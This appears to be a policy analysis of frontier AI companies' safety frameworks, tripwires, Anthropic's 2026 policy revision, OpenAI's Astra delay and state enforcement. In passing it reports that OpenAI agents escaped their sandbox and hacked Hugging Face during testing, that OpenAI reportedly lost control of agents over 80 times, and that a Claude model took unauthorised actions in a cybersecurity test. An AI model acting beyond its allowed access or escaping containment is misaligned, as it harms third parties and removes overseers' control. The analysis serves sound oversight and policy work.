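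A task written into law is harder to drop, since ending it takes another vote. Publishing tripwires jointly with other countries also offers some protection. The international network of institutes has ten members, including the EU, Japan, Kenya, Britain and the United States, and it completed its first guidance on good practice in evaluation in July 2026, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). If the network also published tripwires, a government that changed its mind would have to disown them publicly. Ten members might agree only on weak tripwires, though, so each institute should remain free to recommend stricter ones.

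### Judgements about acceptable risk

Institutes employ scientists, but science can't settle how much risk a country should accept. Participants at the Paris session said that thresholds involve many value judgements, and that putting a number on a risk can hide those judgements. The British committee concluded that the government, which answers to Parliament, must decide which risks society should accept.

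This is a good reason for ministers to choose the acceptable level of risk, but the institute can still work out what each choice would require. Suppose it estimates that, without protections, two people a year would seriously attempt a biological attack with a certain model's help, each with a 10 percent chance of success. That averages one successful attack every five years. The table shows how effective the protections would have to be for each level of risk ministers might choose.

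| Risk that ministers accept | Share of attempts the protections must stop |
|---|---|
| One successful attack in 50 years | 90 percent |
| One in 100 years | 95 percent |
| One in 1,000 years | 99.5 percent |

The institute provides the estimates, ministers choose a row, and red teams test whether a company's protections are good enough. Aviation divides the work in a similar way. The US regulator says failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing should happen no more than once in a billion flight hours, and engineers work out what that means for each part of the aircraft.

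AI estimates are much less reliable. Participants in Paris pointed out that frontier models are new, change constantly, have many uses and have caused few incidents to learn from. Some replied that nuclear power was also new when people began to discuss thresholds for it. In the invented example, if there were 20 attempts a year instead of two, limiting attacks to one every 100 years would mean stopping 99.5 percent of attempts instead of 95 percent. The institute should therefore publish a range for each estimate, so ministers can see how much of the answer depends on their own choice and how much on guesswork about attackers.

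## Checking what companies publish and responding when they weaken it

Officials can compare a company's framework with its competitors' frameworks and with risk management in older industries, though they can't yet compare its tripwires with a safety institute's recommendations. They can then check whether the company followed its framework.

### How the frameworks score

In December 2025, researchers at the nonprofit SaferAI published *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a detailed comparison of this kind. It scores twelve companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. Each score comes with supporting quotations, the reasoning behind it and suggested improvements, so readers can check the scores they care about.

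The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it makes decisions about them. The ideal framework contains a strict if-then commitment, with measurable standards for the danger and the protections. The company bases these standards on the most risk it will accept, stated as a probability and a severity.

No company came close to this ideal. Anthropic scored highest with 34 percent, Cohere scored lowest with 8 percent, and the median was 18 percent. Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field. But they calculated that a company would score 54 percent if it matched the best competitor on each criterion. This is the most useful figure for a policymaker, because a company can't easily call a commitment impractical when a competitor has already made it.

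The gap between the median score and the best existing practice was widest for governance, where the median was 20 percent and the best practice was 75 percent. One governance criterion is whether the company has a dedicated executive in charge of risk. Anthropic scored 75 percent on this criterion because its framework describes a similar position in detail. G42, Cohere and Microsoft scored 25 percent for mentioning a related role without describing it, and the median score was zero. Companies could close much of this gap without new science by appointing a risk executive and writing down what that person may decide.

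But Anthropic's score of 75 percent doesn't show that its officer can stop a release. The officer and the chief executive decide on each Risk Report together, and outsiders can't learn from any score how often the two disagree or who prevails.

Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a written commitment may not match what the company does, that they scored whether commitments were present and not how good they were, and that scoring involves judgement. Their benchmark also comes from an earlier paper led by Siméon Campos, one of Stelling's co-authors. Someone who thinks nuclear power is a poor model for AI would weight the criteria differently.

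A total score can also hide the most important change. If all 65 criteria had equal weight, each would be worth about 1.5 percentage points, so a company could delete its promise to pause with little effect on its ranking. Scores also go out of date quickly. Anthropic ranked first in December 2025 and dropped its implied pledge to pause the following February.

An official with only an hour should therefore read the entries on acceptable risk and on pausing rather than the totals. All twelve companies scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk they would accept, often because they used words such as "severe" without a measurable condition. For major steps such as pausing development, most used phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate". An official can test such a phrase by replacing it with "if we choose to", since a sentence that still means the same after that change doesn't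 commit the company to anything.

### Whether tripwires have changed what companies do

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its stronger "ASL-3" protections, which include filters on dangerous answers, limits on who gets access, and tighter security. The company had not established that the model crossed its threshold for weapons advice, but it could no longer rule this out, and under its policy that was reason enough to act. This looks like a published tripwire working as intended, because Anthropic had described the threshold and the protections in its policy in advance and cited both. The protections were ready by the launch, so meeting the commitment took a lot of work but caused no visible delay.

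OpenAI's case in August 2026 is harder to interpret because two things happened at nearly the same time. In July, its models hacked Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing them. On the evening of 6 August, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber capabilities in Astra, a model that had played no part in the hack. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). News coverage focused on the threshold, with Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) among the first reports. But OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, attributes the slowdown to both events. For most of the measures, the company's own accounts show which event prompted them.

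| What OpenAI did | Main cause |
|---|---|
| Paused some training of its latest models for two weeks | The Hugging Face incident |
| Paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet new security standards | The tripwire |
| Monitored all use of Astra with tools, not only training and tests | The tripwire |
| Held back its largest planned training run until 28 August | Both |
| Delayed parts of Astra's development and release | Mostly the tripwire |

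OpenAI estimated that monitoring added roughly 20 percent to the computing cost of the monitored activity, and said the new security standards had caused great cost and delay to its research.

The company also seems to have read its own threshold cautiously. One way for a model to meet it is to find and exploit unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. The detailed examples OpenAI published involve a browser and an operating system, and a company trying to avoid the threshold could have argued that two systems are not "many".

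The protections are harder to judge. When testers tried to trick the models into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. Other safeguards, such as filters outside the model, may catch much of what Astra doesn't refuse. OpenAI concluded that the protections "sufficiently minimize" the risk, but it did not say what refusal rate would have been too low. Astra launched on 3 September, 27 days after the first announcement. Outsiders can see that the tripwire delayed the model, but they can't tell whether the delay was long enough.

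Anthropic also paused training of unreleased models for several weeks that summer, but the reported explanation does not mention a tripwire. Nolan (2026) reported in *Fortune* that the cause was two incidents disclosed in late July, including one in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a cybersecurity test by Britain's AI Security Institute.

Anthropic's next delay came on 30 November, when Dario Amodei announced that the company had postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January. Anthropic had decided that it needed better alignment, and better security for its weights, than it had at the time. It cited no tripwire, and Amodei said that no specific security incident or concern had prompted the decision, according to Ortutay (2026), *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. In a passage of his essay reproduced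 in StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

This decision resembles an if-then commitment, since training will wait until the protections improve. But Amodei did not tie it to a published threshold, even though Anthropic had told prospective shareholders three weeks earlier that it had met its threshold for automated AI research. Outsiders could not have predicted the delay from Anthropic's policy, and they can't check in January whether the protections are good enough unless the company publishes a standard for them. An official could reasonably ask for that standard now.

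*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's shares rose on the news. One day's trading is weak evidence, but it should make officials a little more sceptical that investors will always punish a company for delaying a release.

Published tripwires made a clear difference for Claude Opus 4 and Astra. In both cases, the company could put the protections in place before launch or within weeks. A tripwire whose protections would take years to build would be a much harder test. Anthropic's policy once implied that the company would stop for as long as that took.

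### Anthropic's February 2026 revision

Anthropic had described its policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its protections kept the risk acceptable. Readers took this to mean the company would pause alone if necessary. On 24 February 2026 Anthropic published version 3.0, which removed that language. Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, writing for GovAI, a research organisation, compared the two versions in detail.

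| | Earlier policy | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| If protections aren't ready | Anthropic would pause, by implication | Implied pledge removed |
| Protections against theft by foreign states | Anthropic's own commitment for a later stage | Recommendation for the whole industry |
| Planning ahead | Protections for two levels beyond current models | Protections for the next level only |
| A model that could replace a junior researcher | A separate threshold, at which Anthropic would explain how it had made the risk acceptable | No separate threshold |
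| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Covered | Removed |
| Sabotage by a model with access to sensitive systems | No separate category | New category |
| Reporting | Reports on individual models | Also a report on overall risk every three to six months |
| Future safety work | Later stages not clearly defined | Published roadmap of specific but non-binding goals |

Anthropic did not lower any protection already in place, and its promise to keep the ASL-3 protections doesn't depend on what competitors do. It also promised to make a significant effort to match a competitor's protections if they would cost about the same and it has strong evidence that they work better.

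A footnote in the old policy already let Anthropic lower its protections in some circumstances. In 2023 it covered only an extreme emergency, such as a reckless actor about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version extended this to cases where a competitor had crossed, or was about to cross, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. Anthropic would then have made a case to the US government for regulation. The company therefore had to start from a high level of protection and justify going lower, whereas under version 3.0 it starts from a lower level and adopts stronger protections if others do or if it has a clear lead.

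#### Karnofsky's reasons

Karnofsky, who worked at Anthropic by then, led the rewrite, partly because he thought the old targets were unachievable. According to GovAI, he stressed how much effort the ASL-3 protections had taken and said that the highest of RAND's five security levels is not currently possible. A company that promises such protections before its next major advance may have to stop development indefinitely or break its promise. Anthropic thought that stopping while others continued would be bad for safety, because less careful companies would take the lead and Anthropic would lose its ability to do useful safety research.

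Karnofsky also worried about pressure on the company's risk assessments. If declaring that a model has crossed a threshold could stop the whole business, the people who decide have a strong reason to conclude that it hasn't, and the public then gets a falsely reassuring picture of the risk. Under the new policy, Anthropic can report that the risk is high and continue anyway.

His remaining reason is that a company can fail to show that a model is safe without showing that it is dangerous. Suppose ten amateurs use the model's help to try a harmless task as hard as making a weapon, and all fail. If the tripwire is a 10 percent chance of success, a model that has just reached it would still produce this result about 35 percent of the time, so the company has not shown that the model is safe. But it also has no evidence of danger that would persuade a competitor or a government to act. A strict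 policy could therefore make the company stop alone for a risk that nobody else accepts is real.

The first argument is convincing, but it is a stronger reason to replace an impossible protection with the best available one than to drop the delay. Anthropic could have promised, for example, to wait up to six months while outside experts checked whether any better protection was feasible.

Some evidence supports the argument about pressure. Anthropic announced in November that it had met its automated-research threshold, when doing so did not automatically require a delay. It might have been slower to say so under the old policy. But under that same policy, it activated its ASL-3 protections without proof that they were necessary. Any rule with real consequences faces this kind of pressure, and the usual remedy is to have someone outside the company make the assessment.

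The evidence is also incomplete, but safety margins are meant for this situation. A company that waits for proof that a model is dangerous may first learn of the danger from an attack.

#### The charge of a broken promise

Critics said that Anthropic had broken a promise. Some said that employees had repeatedly assured them that the policy was binding, and that people had made career decisions on that basis. They also argued that a pledge is worth little if the company can rewrite it whenever keeping it becomes burdensome.

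Karnofsky replied that he had always expected such a new kind of policy to change a lot, and that he had seen few specifics about who had promised what to whom. His 2024 writing discussed escape clauses and treated company commitments mainly as a step towards regulation, but political support for regulation then fell short of his hopes. He did accept that people could easily have got the impression that Anthropic would pause alone, and that the company was responsible for that.

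Anthropic has a partial defence in the text of the old policy, which included the escape clause in its footnotes. It has a weaker defence against the charge that it let people believe the pledge was stronger than it was. The company benefited from that belief for more than two years when recruiting staff and comparing itself with competitors, and didn't correct it until the pledge was about to matter.

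#### GovAI's verdict

Williams and Freund first viewed the revision negatively but became more positive as they studied it. They had already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause, so they preferred an open change to a pledge the company would not follow, or to an escape clause that would tempt it to argue that its models added little risk. They valued the risk reports and the roadmap, particularly because the reports cover some internal models and explain why the company decided to proceed.

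They still had serious concerns. A company that has promised to pause will face strong public criticism if it releases an unsafe model anyway, and a risk report that admits to unacceptable risk will not cause the same reaction. Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. It could have made easy promises that don't depend on competitors, such as a minimum budget for the safety goals in its roadmap. They also argued that if the real problem is that no company can act alone, Anthropic should have been pushing harder for regulation.

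They also feared that other companies would use the revision as an excuse. By July the Future of Life Institute had found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. Anthropic's example can't explain all of this, since in April 2025, ten months before Anthropic's revision, OpenAI had given itself room to relax its requirements.

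Anthropic has since delayed training twice without having pledged to, which supports the view that the old wording mattered less than critics feared. But Anthropic chose the reasons for each delay and its length, whereas the old policy at least let outsiders identify a situation in which the company was supposed to stop.

### Alleged breaches and enforcement

California's SB 53 generally lets a company change its framework, but the company must follow the version in force. Within six weeks of the law taking effect, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required. This was the first prominent allegation that a company had broken that rule, and House members later asked about the model in their letter to OpenAI.

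OpenAI's defence depends on how it reads its safety framework, according to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*. The company said the safeguards against misalignment apply only when high cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" the ability to work independently for long periods, which it believed the model lacked. It admitted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" but said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report released with the model.

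Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, replied that the documents did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project added that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release. That criticism is fair even if OpenAI's reading is correct, because a company that waits to interpret its promise until it has to apply it can choose the most convenient interpretation.

OpenAI also treated two kinds of doubt differently. Its *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* says the company had no definitive evidence that the model reached the "High" cyber threshold but activated the associated safeguards anyway. The company also had no definitive test of whether the model could work independently, but in that case it relied on substitute tests and its experts' judgement, and left the extra safeguards out. For every condition that a safeguard depends on, a framework should say whether the company will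 apply the safeguard when the evidence is unclear.

California's Attorney General would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no public finding or penalty appears to have followed. The allegation remains unproven. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the possible violation "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 requires so little.

The Hugging Face hack exposed a different weakness. California said the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to Mission Local. The law defines incidents narrowly and excludes the kind of safety test that OpenAI was running, as KQED explains. In August OpenAI said the law should go further, although the company had lobbied against it the year before. An expert quoted in Fortune (2026) thought stricter rules might also help OpenAI by creating an obstacle for competitors.

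State officials turned to older laws instead. In August a coalition of 15 states wrote to OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that the states also told the company to stop the kind of testing that had led to the hack. Alabama then opened an investigation under its consumer protection laws. The California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) records that California served a subpoena at the end of September. The state sued on 16 November, according to ABC News' *California sues OpenAI, alleging AI development lacked adequate safeguards* (2026).

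The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of assuring the public that it tested its models in secure environments with robust monitoring, while failing to follow its internal policies. It alleges that hundreds of AI agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, which lasted about two and a half days, and that OpenAI missed earlier signs that its agents had escaped. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to give detailed information about all of these incidents. No court has ruled on these allegations.

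The complaint's first page cites California's unfair-competition and nuisance laws, not SB 53. SB 53 could still play a part, because the unfair-competition law lets the state sue over breaches of other laws. But the choice matters for anyone drafting a disclosure law. The older laws let the state seek an injunction, which could change how OpenAI tests its models. SB 53 doesn't offer that remedy when a company violates its own framework.

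The case also means a company can be sued over any statement it makes about safety, including in a blog post. That should discourage false assurances, but it may also encourage lawyers to delete true, specific statements. Officials will therefore need to watch for frameworks that get shorter in the coming months.

### What to do when a company weakens a commitment

A reviewer can start by saving the old version, because the company may remove it from its website. The reviewer can then put each old commitment in a table next to its replacement and mark it as kept, strengthened, weakened, moved or deleted. "Moved" is a separate label because a company can keep a promise but put it in a document with less legal force, or turn it from a commitment into a recommendation, as Anthropic did with its security target. Zhu's collection of public versions is a good starting point for older changes. Stelling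 and colleagues found that companies had weakened some commitments without clear justification, and they warn that outsiders can't easily tell weakening from sensible adaptation when a company publishes no log of changes.

Most edits to a company's if-then commitments won't matter. Policymakers can find those that do by comparing what the old and new versions would require for the company's newest model. If the old version would have delayed the model and the new one would not, the change is urgent. If both would require the same protections, policymakers have time to raise the change in an ordinary letter.

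The next step is to ask the company why it made the change and give it about two weeks to answer. The best follow-up depends on the reason, and the table covers four likely reasons.

| The company's reason | What to ask for | What would make the reason convincing |
|---|---|---|
| The old protection is impossible | The protection it has achieved, and what prevents the next step | An outside security expert agrees, and the company adopts the best feasible substitute |
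| Competitors aren't bound | Which competitor, which model and which missing protection | The company offers to restore the promise if named competitors make it too |
| The old wording was unclear | The date it noticed, and the result of each reading for its newest model | It raised the problem before any release depended on the answer |
| The danger is smaller than it thought | The new evidence and who has reviewed it | Independent testers reach the same conclusion |

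Anthropic's explanation in February was mainly the second kind. An official could have written to OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta that same week to ask whether they would accept the old pledge if Anthropic restored it. If all three had agreed, Anthropic would have lost much of its case for dropping the pledge. A refusal would have been useful evidence for a legislature deciding whether to require such a pledge.

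The official should then get an outside opinion from a safety institute, a nonprofit such as METR or an independent academic. The reviewer needs the unredacted evidence, a deadline before the next major release and a narrow question, such as "Would the new version allow the company to release a model that the old version would have stopped?" Existing reviews can save time. For example, Anthropic has a third party check every year whether it has followed its main procedural commitments, and an official can ask to see the findings.

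How to escalate depends on whether the company has changed a promise or broken one. If it has lawfully weakened its framework, an attorney general may have no case, but a legislator can call the company to a hearing, a purchasing agency can decline to renew a contract, and a ministry can cite the change in its next progress report. If the company broke a promise that was still in its framework, or gave a misleading account of its conduct, the evidence should go to whoever can enforce the law, which in the EU is the AI Office.

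Enforcement takes much longer than a product launch. California sued OpenAI 118 days after the company disclosed the Hugging Face incident, which is fast for a case of this size, but Astra went from its first warning to release in 27 days. An attorney general who suspects a breach should therefore ask the company to preserve its records in the first week, before anyone knows whether there is a case. The request takes almost no effort and keeps the later steps possible.

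The official should publish the comparison table, the company's reasons and the reviewer's opinion together, even when they favour the company. Companies will have little reason to explain an awkward change if explaining it brings the same headlines as hiding it.

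## Deciding whether to require specific commitments

A prescriptive mandate, in which the law itself sets the tripwires or the protections, could help when a company can lawfully weaken its framework and a lawsuit takes longer than a product launch. Karnofsky advised against such mandates in September 2024. Some of his reasons no longer apply to cyberattacks, but most still apply to biological weapons and automated AI research.

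### The 2024 case for waiting

Karnofsky's advice rests on five premises, which he set out in his Carnegie Endowment paper and in a second paper that December.

1. Tripwires were educated guesses. OpenAI called its own thresholds "speculative", and Google DeepMind said its thresholds came from "preliminary analysis".
2. Evaluations were easier than the real danger, so a pass proved little.
3. Nobody had shown that the mitigations worked. Users could talk models out of their refusals, and developers did not know how to block dangerous requests reliably without blocking nearly everything.
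4. Laws are hard to revise. A company can publish a new framework whenever it learns something, but every change to a statute means another political fight. Taking powers away from an agency can require one too.
5. Voluntary practice would show what works. Companies would try different tests and protections, and legislators could later require the ones that had proved practical.

Karnofsky did not want governments to wait until the science was settled, which he thought could take decades. In the December paper, he suggested laws that "nudge or compel" companies to publish their practices, with features such as third-party audits, while leaving the details to the companies. The disclosure laws in California and Illinois fit that description. He conceded that if extremely dangerous capabilities arrived within a few years, if-then commitments might not be ready to contain them.

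### What SB 1047 would have required

People often cite the veto of California's SB 1047, in the same month as Karnofsky's first paper, as a rejection of premature rules. But the bill contained no tripwires. It covered models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. Their developers would have had to:

- write a safety protocol, publish a redacted copy and follow it;
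- be able to shut the model down completely;
- take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure;
- keep a model off the market if it posed an unreasonable risk of such harm;
- hire an independent auditor every year from 2026, and report safety incidents within 72 hours.

The bill would have let companies choose their own tripwires, but it would have banned unreasonably risky releases whatever a company's protocol said. It was therefore also an early version of the duty of care that senators discussed in 2026. An essay in Transformer, a newsletter on AI policy, describes the bill as forcing companies to develop and keep commitments without dictating their content, which is true of the tripwires but not of the ban.

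Governor Newsom objected that rules based on a model's size and cost could miss smaller, specialised models and give the public a false sense of security. He wanted policy to follow an empirical study of how AI was developing, though he also wrote that California "cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe". A year later he signed SB 53, which uses the same computing threshold as the vetoed bill but drops the ban on risky releases, the shutdown requirement and the audits. The veto therefore shows that even a general standard of care was more than the governor would accept. It provides little evidence about whether fixed tripwires were premature, since nobody had proposed any.

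### Which premises still hold

The first premise, that tripwires are guesses, still holds for biological weapons. In its April 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic wrote that it was hard to be confident whether the model had passed the company's threshold for non-novel weapons. According to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anthropic added that, on a literal reading, "many models already" gave significant help with novel weapons. It said that this reading didn't match the risks it was worried about and that it would probably revise the wording. A law that had copied the April text would have required the strictest protections for models that Anthropic thought didn't need them. But Anthropic could decide by itself that the literal meaning of its commitment didn't count, which is the main complaint of people who want the law to set tripwires.

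Evaluations have improved much more for cyberattacks than for biology. One simulation used by Britain's AI Security Institute has 32 steps, from breaking into a company's network to taking it over. In August 2024, GPT-4o completed fewer than two steps on average. No model completed the whole attack until 2026, when GPT-5.5 did so in two of ten attempts and Anthropic's Mythos Preview in six of ten. The test still doesn't directly measure real crime, but what it measures is now closer to the real danger, and the Hugging Face hack showed that models can break into real systems.

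In biology, models score near the maximum on tests of basic knowledge, but nobody has a standard test of the whole process of making a weapon. In Anthropic trials that come close to such a test, Claude Opus 4 appeared to improve people's written plans by a factor of 1.82 and Opus 4.5 by 1.97, just below the company's warning level of 2. The next model, Opus 4.6, seemed slightly less helpful. The samples were small and the reported results had no margins of error, so the whole pattern could be noise.

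The third premise now holds for one kind of safeguard but not another. Companies have run filters against weapons advice at full commercial scale for more than a year. In his February 2026 post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky wrote that Anthropic would not have made its models so hard to trick without a policy like the one it had. Besides building a filter, staff had to fit it into the company's products, handle complaints about harmless requests that it blocked, judge customers' requests for exemptions, and get other firms that sell the models to run it too. But no company knows how to protect a model's weights from the best-resourced states while developing models quickly.

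Laws remain hard to revise. New York amended the RAISE Act quickly, but lawmakers had agreed to the changes before the governor signed it. That difficulty is a good reason to keep technical details out of statutes, but a weaker reason to avoid mandates, because a statute can set the goal and let an agency update the test for meeting it.

The fifth premise was partly right. Voluntary practice showed that misuse filters are feasible and that some security targets were unrealistic. Legislators have learned little from it about long delays, because no company has had to hold back a model for a year while it built the protections. More voluntary practice is unlikely to change this, since companies have been removing the promises that could lead to such a delay.

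### Whether Karnofsky's conditions have been met

Karnofsky thought regulation might become possible "as soon as two or so years" after September 2024, but only once practices were mature enough for formal standards. That date has passed, so whether practices are mature enough matters more than his timeline.

| What Karnofsky expected first | Position in early December 2026 | Met? |
|---|---|---|
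| More organisations publish commitments | Twelve companies have published frameworks | Mostly |
| Safety institutes advise on tripwires | Neither the British nor the American institute appears to have published one | No |
| Formal industry standards | The EU still relies on its Code of Practice, and Britain's planned international standards are not out | No |
| Qualified outside auditors | METR and a few others review companies, but Illinois's compulsory audits don't start until 2028 | Partly |
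| Practices that have proved workable | Misuse filters and monitoring have, but protection against theft by states has not | Partly |

His conditions don't have to be met for all risks at once. Someone who accepted his argument in 2024 can still reasonably oppose a single mandate covering every risk, but a legislature could require protections against weapons advice, which companies already use, years before it could sensibly set a tripwire for automated research.

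### Requiring what companies already do

By 2026 Karnofsky had concluded, based on the laws that had passed, that legislators find it much easier to require practices developers already follow than practices nobody follows yet, because they care a great deal about not slowing the industry down. Several laws now require a company to have a safety framework, but none comes close to requiring ambitious protections or a pause. He added that this might not last.

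A mandate of this kind would stop companies from dropping a protection when it became expensive, and it would bind competitors that had never adopted it. A law requiring companies to match, on each criterion, the best practice any company has already put in writing would triple the median score on Stelling and colleagues' scale.

A law that requires only what companies already do would not produce the protections that matter most if companies have no commercial reason to develop them. Companies that dislike a costly safeguard can keep it out of the law by not adopting it. The leading companies would have to agree on this, at least tacitly, but there are few of them, which makes agreement easier. Legislators can guard against this by also asking each year which feasible protections no company uses, and why.

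### The case for acting now

Supporters of a mandate argue that companies cannot hold themselves to commitments while their rivals press ahead. The companies largely agree, and Google DeepMind says its framework will reduce risk effectively "only if all relevant organizations provide similar levels of protection". Karnofsky wrote in February that he did not believe a voluntary policy would make any leading company slow down significantly on its own.

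He also thinks the race is not a prisoner's dilemma, in which every company would rather stop together. He expects some companies close to the front would treat a competitor's pause as an opportunity. If he is right, the case for a law is stronger, because a negotiated pledge can only help companies that want the same outcome, whereas a law also binds the ones that don't. He agrees that "We can't leave this up to the companies."

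A second argument is that the danger has arrived. In 2024 Karnofsky wrote that even the best models could not yet cause catastrophic harm of this kind. Since then, OpenAI has released a model that exceeds the company's critical threshold for cyberattacks, and OpenAI's agents have hacked another company. Two days after OpenAI disclosed the hack, House members announced a bill that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). The evidence on biology is much less clear. In February Karnofsky wrote that, nine months after switching on stronger protections and despite a large randomised trial, Anthropic still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

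Transformer warned in 2024 that legislators might be too late if they waited for a model to cross a tripwire and then took another 24 months to act. Astra's release within a month of its first warning suggests that this worry was justified.

The third argument concerns power. On 16 September 2026 twenty organisations and five individuals wrote to the leaders of the Senate, in a letter published by ARI (2026), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. The signatories range from Public Citizen and Consumer Reports to the Institute for Family Studies, and include Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman who sponsored the RAISE Act. They made three requests:

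- the government, "not AI companies", should set binding and enforceable safety standards;
- independent audits should be compulsory;
- federal law should be a minimum that states may exceed.

The letter's signatories argue persuasively that disclosure will keep falling short unless binding standards accompany it, and the evidence on weak frameworks supports them. Waiting for practices to mature also gives companies some control over when they are regulated, since they decide which practices to try and how much to publish about them.

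But the signatories did not say what the standards should be, who in government should write them, or how anyone would measure compliance. They answer well who should decide, but they don't address Karnofsky's question of whether anyone yet knows enough to decide well. A law could satisfy their first request by authorizing an agency to set standards, starting with the risks that testers can already measure.

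### Lock-in and misdirected effort

The best reply to the coalition draws on Anthropic's experience. Its policy required "ASL-3" security, and Karnofsky reports that staff disagreed about whether this meant stopping a skilled employee with authorised access from stealing a model's weights. The company put much of its effort into a few prominent measures, especially limits on how fast data can leave its systems. Karnofsky considers those limits a reasonable bet, but worries that the company neglected many small, dull improvements that would have protected it against more kinds of attack.

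If a statute had set the same target, every developer would have had to pursue it until the legislature changed the law. Karnofsky expects that people who think a rule is unreasonable will follow its wording but ignore its purpose, and that costly rules with small benefits will turn people against safety work in general.

A rough calculation shows how much waste might be acceptable. Suppose a badly chosen rule costs five developers $50 million a year each and the legislature takes three years to fix it, for a total of $750 million. If a catastrophe would cost $100 billion, the rule would break even by cutting the chance of one by 0.75 percentage points over those three years. A badly chosen rule is unlikely to do that, but a well-chosen one plausibly could. The figures are invented, and they leave out Karnofsky's main concern, which is the loss of useful safety work that the same engineers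 would have done instead.

To reduce the risk of locking in outdated methods, legislators can require a result, such as outside testers failing to get weapons advice from a model, and let each company choose how to achieve it. They can also give each technical rule an expiry date, so that an outdated rule lapses unless somebody makes the case for renewing it. A target probably works best when it is ambitious but achievable, so an agency should have to explain how a developer could meet each requirement before imposing it.

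### Common thresholds

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, published in July 2026, is the most detailed attempt to write tripwires that would apply to every company. It proposes minimum thresholds with a shared way of measuring them, and companies could still choose stricter ones.

For cyberattacks and biological weapons, the method calculates the expected yearly harm from each type of attack by multiplying the number of attempts a year by the chance of success and the harm from each success. The harm due to AI is the total with the model minus the total without it. The method then adjusts the result by a factor for how widely the company releases the model. The factor is 1 if any paying customer can use the model, lower if access is restricted, and can be higher if the company publishes the weights.

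To use invented numbers, suppose criminals attempt 1,000 ransomware attacks a year, 5 percent succeed, and each success costs $1 million. The annual harm is $50 million. With a new model, they attempt 1,200 and 8 percent succeed, so the harm rises by $46 million to $96 million. If selling only to vetted customers cuts that increase to a tenth, the model adds $4.6 million in harm.

The paper estimates that public access to a model like Mythos Preview could add about $68 billion a year to global cybercrime damage, which it puts at $500 billion. To keep the added damage below $1 billion, a company would have to cut exposure to about 1.5 percent of the public level. These numbers are very uncertain. The estimate for existing damage could be five times too high or half the true figure, and the researchers chose many of the other inputs themselves and assumed that defenders get no help from AI.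 Nearly three-quarters of the extra harm comes from common crimes such as phishing, and Karnofsky warned in 2024 that if-then commitments suit a few large catastrophes better than many small incidents. But even without the common crimes, public access would still add about $18 billion a year, well above the $1 billion limit.

A model would cross the proposed cyber tripwire by completing the whole 32-step attack at least some of the time, with a fixed computing budget and a number of attempts chosen in advance. This test does not depend on the dollar figures. Both GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview would have crossed the tripwire in April. At the time, OpenAI added safeguards because of its own threshold, while Anthropic had no cyber threshold. Anthropic limited access to Mythos Preview even though its policy did not require it to.

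The rule needs one change before it becomes law, because a single lucky attempt can trigger it. It is meant to prevent this by requiring the lower end of the confidence interval for the success rate to be above zero, but with the method the paper names, one success is always enough to meet that requirement. A model that succeeds 5 percent of the time would therefore have a 40 percent chance of triggering the rule in ten attempts and a 92 percent chance in fifty. A regulator could fix the number of attempts and require the lower end to exceed, say, 5 percent. On ten attempts, Mythos Preview would meet that threshold, with a lower end of about 26 percent, and GPT-5.5 would not, with about 3 percent. Statistics can't settle whether GPT-5.5 should trigger the rule, because that is a judgement about risk.

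For biological weapons, the paper concludes that nobody can defend a minimum threshold yet. It divides an attack into six stages, from choosing an agent to avoiding detection, and multiplies the chances of success at each. Models already help a lot with planning, but the physical stages (obtaining materials, preparing the weapon and releasing it) still hold most attackers back. Researchers have no record of modern attacks from which to estimate those chances, and experts have not yet agreed on estimates for each stage. The paper adds that laboratory automation is making the physical stages easier, so they may not hold most attackers back for long.

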